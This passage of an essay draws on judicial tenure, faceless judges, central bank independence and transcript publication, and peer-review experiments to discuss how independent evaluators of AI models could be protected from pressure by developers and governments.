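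The longer sentences may have been right. Nobody can measure the correct sentence for a robbery in the way that researchers in Gujarat could re-measure chimney smoke. In national surveys between 1972 and 2006, 83% of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough, so elections may have been making judges follow voters' wishes, as they are meant to. But Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which nearly everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer people thought the sentence too lenient after reading a detailed account of the court proceedings. Judges may therefore be responding to opinions that voters would change if they knew more.

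These effects are also less common than the first studies suggested. In *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*, Dippel and Poyker examined ten states and found a cycle in only three: Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. They think the amount of competition judges face best explains the difference between states. Results from Kansas fit this explanation, because Gordon and Huber found a cycle in counties with partisan judicial elections but none in counties with retention votes. Pennsylvania fits less well, since nobody can run against a sitting judge there.

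If competition is the main cause, a renewable contract may do little harm to an AI evaluator whom a developer would struggle to replace, but it would do more harm to one with several rivals ready to take over. Having many qualified evaluators makes random assignment easier, but it could increase the harm where the developer still chooses the evaluator.

### What secure tenure costs

Secure jobs have not produced clearly better judges. In *Professionals or Politicians* (2010), Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner compared appointed and elected judges on the highest courts of American states. Appointed judges wrote slightly better opinions, as measured by citations from other courts, but elected judges wrote more opinions and seemed no less independent. Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod found in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* (2015) that judges' work suffered when they were up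 for election, perhaps because campaigning took up their time. But they later found that state supreme courts performed better after states introduced mandatory retirement, so a secure job may work best with a fixed end date.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, the drawback of tenure is that nobody can remove a bad official. Guim, in *The Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, argues that tenure can also endanger good officials. A government gains little by attacking a judge whose term ends next year, but it may gain a lot by removing one who would otherwise stay for decades. Ecuador's constitution gave Supreme Court judges life tenure, yet the country had three different Supreme Courts between 1998 and 2005. In one case, a single judge's actions set off the attack. The president could not discipline that judge alone, which made him more inclined to dismiss the whole court.

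Governments in Argentina and Peru also purged courts whose judges had life tenure. But these are only examples, and leaders so willing to ignore a constitution might have removed judges with short terms too.

Costa Rica has had more success with renewable terms. The judges of its constitutional chamber serve renewable eight-year terms and outsiders can see their votes, so Dunoff and Pollack's argument predicts low independence, but Guim describes the chamber as one of the most independent courts in the region. Its judges keep their posts automatically unless a majority of the legislature votes against them, and no party controls enough votes to remove a judge alone.

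He illustrates the effect with a five-member body that appoints judges by majority vote. Ten different groups of three could keep a judge in office, so she can risk angering some of her supporters. Renewable contracts for AI evaluators should likewise be safer if they renew automatically and several parties with conflicting interests must agree to end them.

### Faceless judges in Peru and Colombia

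Visible votes also let judges seek favours. According to Guim, judges across Venezuela regularly dissented between 2000 and 2004 when their courts ruled against President Hugo Chávez's government in important cases, to signal their loyalty. Three dismissed judges later told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that colleagues who dissented in this way had kept their jobs or been promoted. Secret votes would make such signals harder to send.

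Peru and Colombia hid the identities of judges. Anonymous judges tried terrorism cases in Peru from 1992 to 1997. Before then, judges had often acquitted suspected members of violent groups such as the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, because they were afraid to convict. The "faceless" judges sat behind one-way mirrors, spoke through devices that disguised their voices, and signed with code numbers. Colombia used faceless judges for more than nine years to protect them from guerrillas and from drug traffickers who made judges choose between a bribe and death.

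Guim writes that convictions rose in both Peru and Colombia, but that the secrecy failed. In Peru, the Shining Path responded with more violence against judges and prosecutors in general, and people in the courts soon leaked the names of the faceless judges to protect their own lives and jobs. In Colombia, faceless judges were exceptionally lenient towards defendants with enough power or connections to obtain leaks. He concludes that anonymity is "a mere parchment barrier" unless everyone who knows a name has a reason to keep it secret.

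He applies the same logic to a country that loses an international case by two votes to one and doesn't know who dissented. The country can threaten to block the reappointment of two of the three judges, chosen at random. The judge who sided with the country then has a two-in-three chance of losing her job unless she reveals how she voted. If the country believes her, it also knows how the other two voted. Either of them could falsely claim to have dissented, so she might have to leak a draft to prove that she did.

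Garbled surveys would protect less against such threats, because they rely on a wrongdoer's reluctance to punish people who kept quiet, and the Shining Path was willing to attack people at random. A developer could use a milder form of this tactic, cutting off a non-profit's access until someone revealed who had written an alarm, which would give the author's colleagues a reason to name her.

Guim's account of the leaks relies largely on newspaper articles from 1991 and 1992, when both systems were new, and he does not compare the number of attacks on judges before and after the systems were introduced. His account explains how secrecy can break down, but it can't show how often that happened or whether secrecy saved some judges' lives.

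Anonymity can free judges to convict the guilty without fear of revenge, but it can also let them convict carelessly, so more convictions do not mean more accurate verdicts. From 1996, a special commission reviewed Peruvian terrorism cases, and the government pardoned several hundred people as innocent.

In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court considered the cases of four Chileans whom faceless military judges had sentenced to life in prison for treason. It held that Peru had violated their right to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and ordered a new trial. The defendants did not know who their judges were, so they could not assess the judges' competence or find out whether any of them had a reason to step aside. The court also objected that the armed forces were trying the same people they were fighting.

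A developer whose model was flagged by an anonymous evaluator would have a similar complaint, because it could not check whether a rival had been paying the evaluator. The complaint would be weaker than a defendant's, since the developer could rerun the tests and publish the results.

Faceless judges were hidden from the defendants, but the state prosecuting the case knew who the judges were and could put pressure on them. Holding AI evaluators' names in escrow would have the same weakness if the body holding the names had a stake in the findings. For example, a government that wanted a domestic company to release its model quickly would be a poor choice to hold them.

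Mexico's constitutional reform of 2024 revived the idea by allowing the authorities to conceal the identities of judges in organised crime cases, but it also made judges stand for popular election. Voters can hardly hold a judge to account for rulings they cannot trace to her.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. Its judges serve single nine-year terms and can publish their disagreements, the combination Dunoff and Pollack recommend. The United States is not a member and has no vote on who serves, but it can freeze the American assets of anyone it sanctions and bar Americans from doing business with them.

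President Trump issued an executive order in February 2025 that authorised sanctions on ICC officials, and in June his administration used it against four judges. The State Department said it sanctioned two of them for helping to authorise an investigation in Afghanistan that covered US personnel, and the other two for approving arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. It could match judges to rulings because the court had made public who took part.

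On 18 August 2026, the administration sanctioned two more officials under the order, court president Tomoko Akane and senior trial lawyer Abdoulaye Seye, as reported in Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). The court called the sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

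On 9 October, the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the US government objected to the court's jurisdiction over crimes by US nationals abroad.

Tenure protected these judges from the states that had elected them, but not from the US, which had no part in their appointment. Anonymity might have spared some of them in 2025, when the US was sanctioning individual judges for their rulings. It would not have helped in October, because the US did not need names to sanction the whole court. Even with a guaranteed term and public funding, an AI evaluator could be similarly exposed to pressure from a foreign government or from a company whose cloud computing it needs. To protect it, a government would have to arrange alternative suppliers and legal help in advance.

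Three of the sanctioned judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. To win, they need American federal judges, who have life tenure and sign their rulings, to decide against the American government.

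## Central banks: independence, published votes and political pressure

Central banks set short-term interest rates, which governments facing an election usually want low. Governors of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), serve long terms and put their names to their decisions, as US federal judges do. Economists have spent decades measuring whether such protection works. Since 2025, President Trump has tested it by trying to fire one governor, while federal prosecutors investigated the Fed's chair.

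### Why governments give up control of interest rates

Even a government that cares only about its citizens has trouble keeping a promise of low inflation, as Kydland and Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Once firms and unions have agreed wages based on that promise, a little surprise inflation would make labour cheaper and lead firms to hire, so the government is tempted to break its word. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, and the country ends up with inflation but no extra jobs. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan stops being best once other people have acted on it.

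Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). The government should hand the decision to a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a simple version of his model, society wants zero inflation and wants output to exceed its normal level by k. Its loss is

π² + λ(y − k)²

where π is inflation, y is output relative to normal, and λ is the weight society gives to output. Output departs from normal only if inflation differs from what people expected, πᵉ, or if an economic shock ε arrives:

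y = π − πᵉ + ε

The policymaker chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations. If those expectations are right on average, inflation averages λk and output equals ε/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and k = 2%, inflation averages 2%, but average output is no higher than normal.

A banker who gives output a weight of only 0.25 brings average inflation down to 0.5%, but she does less to cushion shocks. A shock that would cut output by 2% if nobody responded cuts it by 1% under the government and by 1.6% under her. Rogoff showed that the best banker gives output less weight than society does, but more than zero.

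AI developers face a similar temptation. A company may sincerely promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test, then find it very expensive to keep that promise once the model is trained. Outsiders have more reason to believe the promise if the decision belongs to an evaluator who cares less about the release date. By Rogoff's reasoning, the evaluator should be somewhat more cautious than the public, but not so cautious that they ignore the benefits of releasing a useful model.

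### Independence on paper and in practice

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 features. Limits on lending to the government make up half the score. The rules for appointing and dismissing the governor make up a fifth, and the rest covers the bank's goals and who decides policy.

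Governments don't always follow these laws, so Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its governor. Between 1950 and 1989, Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, so a governor lasted about 13 months, while Iceland averaged 0.03. Above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, governors typically leave sooner than the politicians who appoint them. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where turnover was the better predictor of inflation.

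Low turnover can mislead, however, because a governor who always obeys the government may also keep the job for decades. Similarly, a developer may never have dropped an evaluator because its evaluators always did what it wanted.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) provides the best-known evidence for rich countries, comparing 16 of them from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent, and their inflation averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence showed no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to worsen either. This is a little better than Rogoff's model predicts, because in that model a conservative central banker makes output less stable.

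Studies with wider samples disagree on whether central bank independence is associated with lower inflation. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) let the effect differ between more than 100 countries and found a significant link in only a minority of them. *More Effective than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation across 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013.

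### Does independence cause low inflation?

Germans who remembered hyperinflation may have wanted both stable prices and a central bank that would deliver them. If so, we can learn little from comparing Germany with Spain about what would happen if Spain copied Germany's law. Adam Posen similarly argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that central banks are independent where the financial industry dislikes inflation and is politically strong enough to defend them. Once he accounted for that strength, legal independence did not help explain differences in inflation.

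Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* that high inflation also makes a governor's departure more likely. Some of the link between turnover and inflation therefore reflects governments sacking governors after prices have risen.

Still, culture can't explain everything. When a new British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, the inflation rate implied by bond prices fell within days, though British attitudes to inflation had presumably not changed that week. The fall shows that investors expected the reform to lower inflation, but it doesn't show that the reform did so.

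*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that central bank reforms lowered inflation most where politicians faced moderate constraints. A new statute did little where rulers could ignore the law, and there was less to fix where other institutions already restrained them. Similarly, a contract promising an AI evaluator independence may achieve least at the companies that most need checking, unless a court or regulator can enforce it.

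### How presidents press the Fed

A government can pressure central bankers without changing any law. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) searched reports on 118 central banks for signs of such pressure. Most of it was for lower interest rates, and higher inflation tended to follow.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to measure their private contact with Fed officials. It finds more than 800 meetings and calls, 92% of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. These counts don't measure how often presidents threatened the Fed, since a president may simply want advice in a recession.

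To separate the two, Drechsel used a case where the motive is fairly clear. Nixon wanted a strong economy before the 1972 election, and spoke with Fed chair Arthur Burns 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. According to Drechsel's column for CEPR, a network of economists, Burns wrote in his diary that Nixon urged him to expand the money supply. Drechsel used a statistical model to find shocks that raise the number of contacts, lower interest rates and raise prices, and assumed that such a shock was the main reason for the surge in contacts in late 1971.

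In the model, ten extra contacts in a quarter are associated with interest rates one percentage point lower at first and prices about 4% higher after several years. Drechsel estimates that six months of pressure at half Nixon's level, or 17 contacts, raises prices by about 7% over a decade. He finds little sign that output or employment rises, so Nixon-style pressure seems to cause inflation without producing the boom that a government wants.

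The model partly assumes its conclusion, because a shock counts as political pressure only if prices rise at first. Drechsel used the data to estimate how large and lasting the rise was. The early 1970s also brought many other economic shocks, as Handlan (2024) pointed out in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on an earlier draft. As the main check, Drechsel looked for a general inflationary shock in 1971 without using the data on contacts, and found that it raised prices only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to the original ones.

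Drechsel thinks political pressure is more inflationary than an ordinary rate cut because people can see it. If they notice a president pressuring the Fed, they expect more inflation, and firms and workers act on that expectation. A central banker who refuses to give in may therefore still face some of the resulting inflation. AI evaluators have a similar problem, since customers who hear that a developer pressured its evaluators have reason to doubt every pass, including those the evaluators gave honestly.

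Financial markets react only slightly to public pressure on the Fed. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) used three AI models to classify Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 and kept the classifications on which at least two agreed. Each public call for lower rates reduced expected rates over the next three months by about 0.01 percentage points. The Fed normally moves rates in steps of 0.25 points, so this is roughly equivalent to a 4-percentage-point rise in the chance of a cut. Calls for higher rates had no detectable effect.

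Baretti and colleagues found that investors reacted more strongly to politicians' calls for rate cuts when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration. Politicians might call for cuts when the economy already needs them, but economic conditions alone would not easily explain this difference. The effect was at least as strong outside Trump's presidencies. Investors evidently think that how governors respond to pressure depends on who appointed them.

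### The investigation of Jerome Powell

Trump's campaign against Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026, went well beyond asking for lower interest rates. Trump and his deputies made at least 100 statements attacking Powell and pressing him to cut rates, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. Federal prosecutors then opened a criminal investigation into renovations of the Fed's buildings and Powell's brief Senate testimony about them, and served two subpoenas for records.

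Powell made the subpoenas public in January 2026, and the Fed's board asked the court to block them. Judge James Boasberg blocked them in March. He found that their main and perhaps only purpose was to "harass and pressure" Powell into yielding or resigning, and that the government had no evidence of a crime. In April he refused to reconsider, as CBS News' *Judge denies Justice Department request to revive Federal Reserve subpoenas* reported.

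The Justice Department dropped the case on 24 April. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, had refused to support Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, until the investigation was resolved. According to Rugaber and Tucker (2026), in *Justice Department drops criminal probe of Fed chair Powell, likely clearing way*, his refusal effectively blocked Warsh's confirmation. In June, Boasberg declined to erase his ruling, as Perera (2026) reports in *DC Judge Refuses To Wipe DOJ's Powell Subpoena Loss*.

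Powell's prominence made him an easy target, but it also helped him. He could answer the president in a video that news organisations covered, and a senator could take up his cause. The Fed was also willing to go to court, and its board, rather than Powell himself, asked the judge to block the subpoenas. A little-known analyst at a non-profit would be just as exposed if her name were on a report, but she would have much less help unless her employer or a legal defence fund had agreed in advance to provide it.

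### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025, the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing governor Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed, by claiming two homes as her main residence. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced five days later that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook denies fraud, and prosecutors have not charged her.

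Cook sued, and a district court let her keep her job while the case continued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that Cook should have received notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegation was a good enough reason to remove her.

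The majority said that the bar for removal is substantial and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. With a lower bar, according to the ruling's official summary, almost any misstep could serve as a pretext, and a governor would know this when deciding how to vote. But the Court also rejected Cook's narrow definition of "cause", so she might still lose her job over an old mortgage application.

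The protection also applies to very few people. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only current exception to the rule that presidents can fire senior executive officials at will. The exception rests on the long history of independent national banks in the United States. A new federal AI regulator would have no such history, so Congress might be unable to give its head the tenure that Cook has.

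In September 2026 the Fed raised interest rates, even though Warsh, Trump's appointee, now chaired it. Trump and some of his advisers blamed the rate-setting committee, on which Cook has one of 12 votes. On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" into her mortgages (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*). The new committee will advise whether there is cause to fire her, and is meant to satisfy the Supreme Court's demand for notice and a hearing.

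The committee's three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his appointee as head of another federal agency and his pick for Labor Secretary. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for "a predetermined decision", and on 17 November she declined to appear, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee has said it may hold her absence against her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to 14 December. Both sides have asked the district court to pause her lawsuit.

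A right to a hearing gives much less protection if the accuser chooses the panel. An AI evaluator with a fixed term would also need a rule on whether she can be removed for conduct before her appointment. Without one, a developer that disliked a warning she raised could search her old tax returns for a reason to have her removed.

Cook has kept voting so far. Large committees also limit the effect of removing one member. Removing Cook would change one vote in 12, and five of the others belong to presidents of regional Fed banks, whom the US president plays no part in choosing. A developer would likewise gain less from removing one evaluator if several independent bodies each appointed part of the team.

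### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

The Fed had long published who voted for and against each decision, but not what each person said in the meeting. Staff taped the discussions to help them write minutes, and most members didn't know that the Fed was keeping typed transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chair Alan Greenspan acknowledged that the Fed had transcripts going back to 1976. The Fed soon agreed to publish each transcript five years after the meeting.

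This gave researchers an unusually good test of individual visibility. They could compare what members had said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the public would eventually read it, while the members' terms and voting rules stayed the same.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) looked at how often members openly disagreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed, and found that they became less willing to do so after 1993. Members' votes had been public all along, so the most likely explanation is that they grew more careful about what they said.

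Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyse the topics members discussed throughout Greenspan's time as chair, from 1987 to 2006, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. Comparing meetings before and after 1993 would also pick up changes in the economy. They therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation still to build, so publication should affect them more. (Prat also developed the theory that experts conform when others can see what they recommend.)

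They found two opposite effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and used more numbers, which suggests they had prepared more. When it went on to discuss interest rate decisions, they stayed closer to Greenspan's topics and debated less.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others later talked about. They found that newer members became more influential after 1993 and concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because members can take up a colleague's topic without making better decisions. The method also cannot detect a change that affected new and experienced members equally.

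The two papers agree about conformity. They differ on preparation because Meade and Stasavage counted disagreements, which could show people holding back but not people preparing more. An AI evaluation team that published its internal discussions should expect both more conformity and more preparation, and could try to get the preparation without the conformity. For example, each member could write down her reading of the evidence before hearing the team leader's view, and the team could publish those notes but keep the later debate private.

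The Fed's members changed their behaviour at once, although outsiders could not read a new transcript for five years. Many members could expect their careers to last longer than that. Delaying publication of an AI evaluator's comments is therefore unlikely to make her speak as freely as she would in private, unless the delay is long compared with the time she expects to stay in the field.

### Named votes in London, unnamed views in Frankfurt

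| Committee | Terms of members most exposed to governments | Are votes published by name? | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Governors: 14 years | Yes | Transcript after five years |
| Bank of England | Outside members: three years, renewable once | Yes | Transcript of the decision meeting after eight years |
| European Central Bank | National governors: at least five years, often renewable | No | Account without names after about four weeks |

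The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted. It publishes transcripts after eight years, a delay that follows a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed. Warsh wanted members to be able to try out ideas in private, so the transcripts cover only the meeting where members decide, not their earlier discussions.

The finance minister appoints the four outside members and can see their votes before deciding whether to reappoint them. Dunoff and Pollack consider this combination dangerous for judges. Some evidence suggests that members think about their audience, though not necessarily the minister. *First Impressions Matter* (Hansen and McMahon, 2016) found that new members tended to vote for higher interest rates at first and softened later, as if to establish that they were tough on inflation.

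The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for countries whose governments often want different policies. Most members of its Governing Council are heads of national central banks, and their own governments usually have a say in whether they get another term. The ECB publishes an account of the arguments but does not disclose who made them or how anyone voted. This secrecy protects members from their governments, just as secret votes protect judges of the EU Court of Justice.

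When the ECB began work, economists argued over whether it should publish its council members' votes. Willem Buiter, then a member of the Bank of England's committee, complained in *Alice in Euroland* (1999) that citizens could not hold members to account without seeing their votes. Otmar Issing, the ECB's chief economist, replied that the council was collectively responsible, and that published votes would encourage people to judge members by whether they had served their own country. Buiter's objection matters more when members can be careless without anyone noticing, while Issing's matters more when members' national governments are watching them closely.

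Members sometimes give up this protection themselves. In September 2019 the ECB decided to resume buying bonds, and the heads of the German, Dutch and Austrian central banks soon criticised the decision in public. They had little to fear, because many people in their countries agreed with them. A member who had defied opinion at home had good reason to stay quiet, so the public learned about the disagreements that members found convenient to reveal.

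A committee can also publish its vote count without naming who voted which way. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) found in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* that disagreement on the Bank of England's committee helped predict later changes in interest rates. She measured disagreement as the gap between the average rate members voted for and the rate the committee set, which anyone can calculate without names. Customers would likewise learn something from hearing that two of seven evaluators had wanted to raise an alarm about a model that passed.

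This works less well for small teams. If a developer knows the three members of a team and reads that one dissented, it has a one-in-three chance of guessing who, and may do much better if it knows their earlier work. A count of votes across several teams would be harder to trace to individuals.

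## Peer reviewers: signed and anonymous reports

When a scientist submits a paper, an editor asks a few outside experts, called reviewers, whether it deserves publication. At most journals in biology and medicine, the author reads the reviewers' criticisms but doesn't learn their names, much as the European Central Bank publishes its council's arguments without saying who made them. Any one paper matters much less than an interest rate or a prison sentence, so journals have been willing to run experiments in which randomly chosen reviewers must reveal their names.

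### Who knows the reviewer's name

Journals and conferences use several arrangements:

- Single-blind review: reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it.
- Double-blind review: neither side knows the other.
- Signed review: authors learn who reviewed their paper.
- Published review: anyone can read the reports, with or without the reviewers' names.

People often use "open peer review" to mean either publishing reviewers' reports or telling authors who reviewed their paper. *The present and future of peer review* separates the two, because a journal can publish a report without naming the reviewer, or name the reviewer to the author without publishing anything.

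The editor normally chooses the anonymous reviewers and knows who wrote each report. She can disregard a lazy review, ask for a better one, or never invite that reviewer again. Anonymous reviewers are therefore accountable only to the editor, and everyone else has to trust her to do something about bad work.

### Three trials of signing

van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, took 125 consecutive papers at the BMJ, a general medical journal, and sent each to two reviewers. They asked one of the two, chosen at random, to let the author know who they were, while the other stayed anonymous. Two editors then scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind it was. The researchers decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

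*The academic impact of Open Science*, a survey of the research, finds that naming reviewers has had neutral to positive effects on quality. The main positive result from a randomised trial comes from Walsh and others (2000). They asked the 322 reviewers of the British Journal of Psychiatry whether they would sign, and 245 agreed. They then randomly chose, for each of 408 reviews by these volunteers, whether to tell the author the reviewer's name.

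The BMJ later made signing its normal practice. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports a trial in which every reviewer signed their report to the author, but only about half the papers went to reviewers who were told that their report might also appear online. The researchers randomised 558 papers and could use 471 in the analysis.

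In the table, the result for the more visible group comes first.

| Trial | Quality, 1 to 5 | Recommendation | Time spent | Refused to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | 3.09 v 3.06 | For publication: 56% v 51% | No significant difference | 35% v 23% |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | 3.35 v 3.14 | For rejection: 18% v 33% | 2.05 v 1.65 hours | No comparison, since all had agreed to sign |
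| BMJ, 2010 | 3.40 v 3.36 | For acceptance: 62% v 57% | 182 v 157 minutes | No comparison, since reviewers accepted before learning their group |

Being more visible did not make reviews worse in any trial. The psychiatrists' signed reviews were significantly better, but by only 0.21 points, about half the difference that either journal thought would matter to an editor. They were also a little more courteous (4.51 v 4.27 out of 5), although hardly any reviewers were rude in either group. In the two trials that found a difference in time, the more visible reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer, so visibility does seem to make reviewers put in some extra effort.

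The recommendations are more worrying for anyone who needs reviewers to report problems honestly. In all three trials, reviewers tended to be more lenient when more people could see their names, though the difference was statistically significant only in the psychiatry trial. There, signing cut recommendations to reject by nearly half. Nobody knows how many of those papers deserved rejection, so the signed reviewers may have been too lenient or the anonymous ones too harsh. An AI evaluator who softened her findings this much would let many more dangerous models through.

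The quality scores measure whether a review is thorough and constructive, but a thorough review can still be mistaken, so the scores don't show which group was right. Another trial, described by van Rooyen and colleagues, came closer to measuring accuracy. In it, 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, and those whose names would go to the authors were no better than the others at finding its errors. That suggests reviewers put some of the extra effort into how their reviews read.

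### Who refuses to sign

In the 1999 trial, 44 of the 125 reviewers first asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 29 of the 125 promised anonymity. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499), and the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. Only nine of the 44 said they declined mainly because they opposed open review.

The 2010 paper reports a much higher refusal rate of 55% and links it to the prospect of online posting. Its design can't show this link, because reviewers had to accept or decline before they knew whether their own report might go online. The two groups accepted at almost the same rate, and nobody withdrew after finding out. The people who most disliked the idea of posting had probably already declined, so the trial may understate how posting would affect reviewers in general.

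Reviewers who refuse to sign may not be much of a loss. At the British Journal of Psychiatry, people who had not agreed to sign went on reviewing as usual, and their 57 reviews scored only 2.78. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, threats drive able people out of public office, whereas here the weaker reviewers were the ones who did not agree to sign. But an AI evaluator who signs might be giving up her best chance of a well-paid job, while a psychiatrist who signs a review risks little more than an awkward conversation at a conference.

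Very few reviewers sign their reports when they can choose freely. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied five Elsevier journals that began publishing the reviews of accepted papers but let reviewers withhold their names. Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named. Reviewers made this choice after writing their reviews, and those who signed had made noticeably more positive recommendations. A reader who saw only the signed reports would therefore overestimate how favorable reviewers were.

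Publishing the reports had little effect otherwise. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but acceptance was already falling, and similar journals outside the pilot saw the same decline. After accounting for such trends, Bravo and colleagues found no significant effect of the pilot on willingness to review, recommendations or speed. The journals were not chosen at random, and one of the researchers worked for Elsevier, but the study covers 18,525 reviews, far more than any of the trials. It suggests that a journal can publish its reviews without discouraging reviewers, as long as they can stay anonymous.

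Reviewers may also behave differently when they know each other's names. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a 2022 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Reviewers discussing a paper were randomly assigned to see their fellow reviewers' names or have them hidden, while the senior researcher overseeing each discussion could always see them. Final decisions were closer to senior reviewers' scores when the reviewers could see the names too. Hiding names did not make reviewers less polite. About 7% of survey respondents said they had experienced dishonest behaviour, there or elsewhere, because reviewers knew each other's identities. AI evaluators who write down their readings of the evidence before discussing them could therefore leave their names off what they write.

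### The OpenReview leak

The medical trials provide little evidence about pressure on reviewers, because authors had few ways to punish them. The BMJ asked authors and reviewers to report any harm caused by signing, and in nearly five years it received one report. Van Rooyen and colleagues think this is partly because general medicine has so many potential reviewers that feuds are less likely than in a small field.

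A much worse case occurred in machine learning in November 2025. Many AI conferences run their reviewing on a website called OpenReview. One of them, ICLR, uses double-blind review, with an area chair acting as editor for each paper. On 27 November, ICLR's organisers learned that a flaw in OpenReview let outsiders look up the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour, but somebody had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers. The next morning the organisers found that a commenter had posted reviewers' names under 600 papers.

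ICLR first reported that the leak affected 45% of the conference, but 10,000 papers would be slightly more than half of the 19,525 valid submissions it later counted.

The organisers also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. In a retrospective, ICLR added that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores, and that it had banned offending members of its own community and rejected their papers. The organisers had access to the complaints, but they have not said how many reviewers received threats or bribes, what the outsiders wanted, or whether any scores changed as a result. Stories of widespread bribery are therefore still rumour. So is the claim that people had been exploiting the flaw since 11 November, which ICLR received in reports but described only as a possibility.

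It is also easy to blame the wrong people. ACL Rolling Review runs peer review for research on language technology. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that server logs showed the identities of area chairs or senior area chairs had been compromised for nine papers in its system. ACL Rolling Review replaced the chairs as a precaution but had no evidence that the papers' authors had made the queries that exposed them.

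Whoever was behind it, pressing a single reviewer could have changed the decision on a paper. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models what would happen if ICLR accepted the papers with the highest average scores. If one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one step, the decision would change for about 30% of papers. Area chairs don't follow the averages strictly, but a reviewer's score clearly has a large influence.

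### How the organisers responded

The same day, ICLR stopped reviewers from editing their reviews. It then reset all reviews and scores to the start of the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair, whose name had not leaked. This removed most of the reason to pressure anyone, because the reviewers whose names were public could no longer change their reviews or scores, and outsiders did not know who would now decide on each paper.

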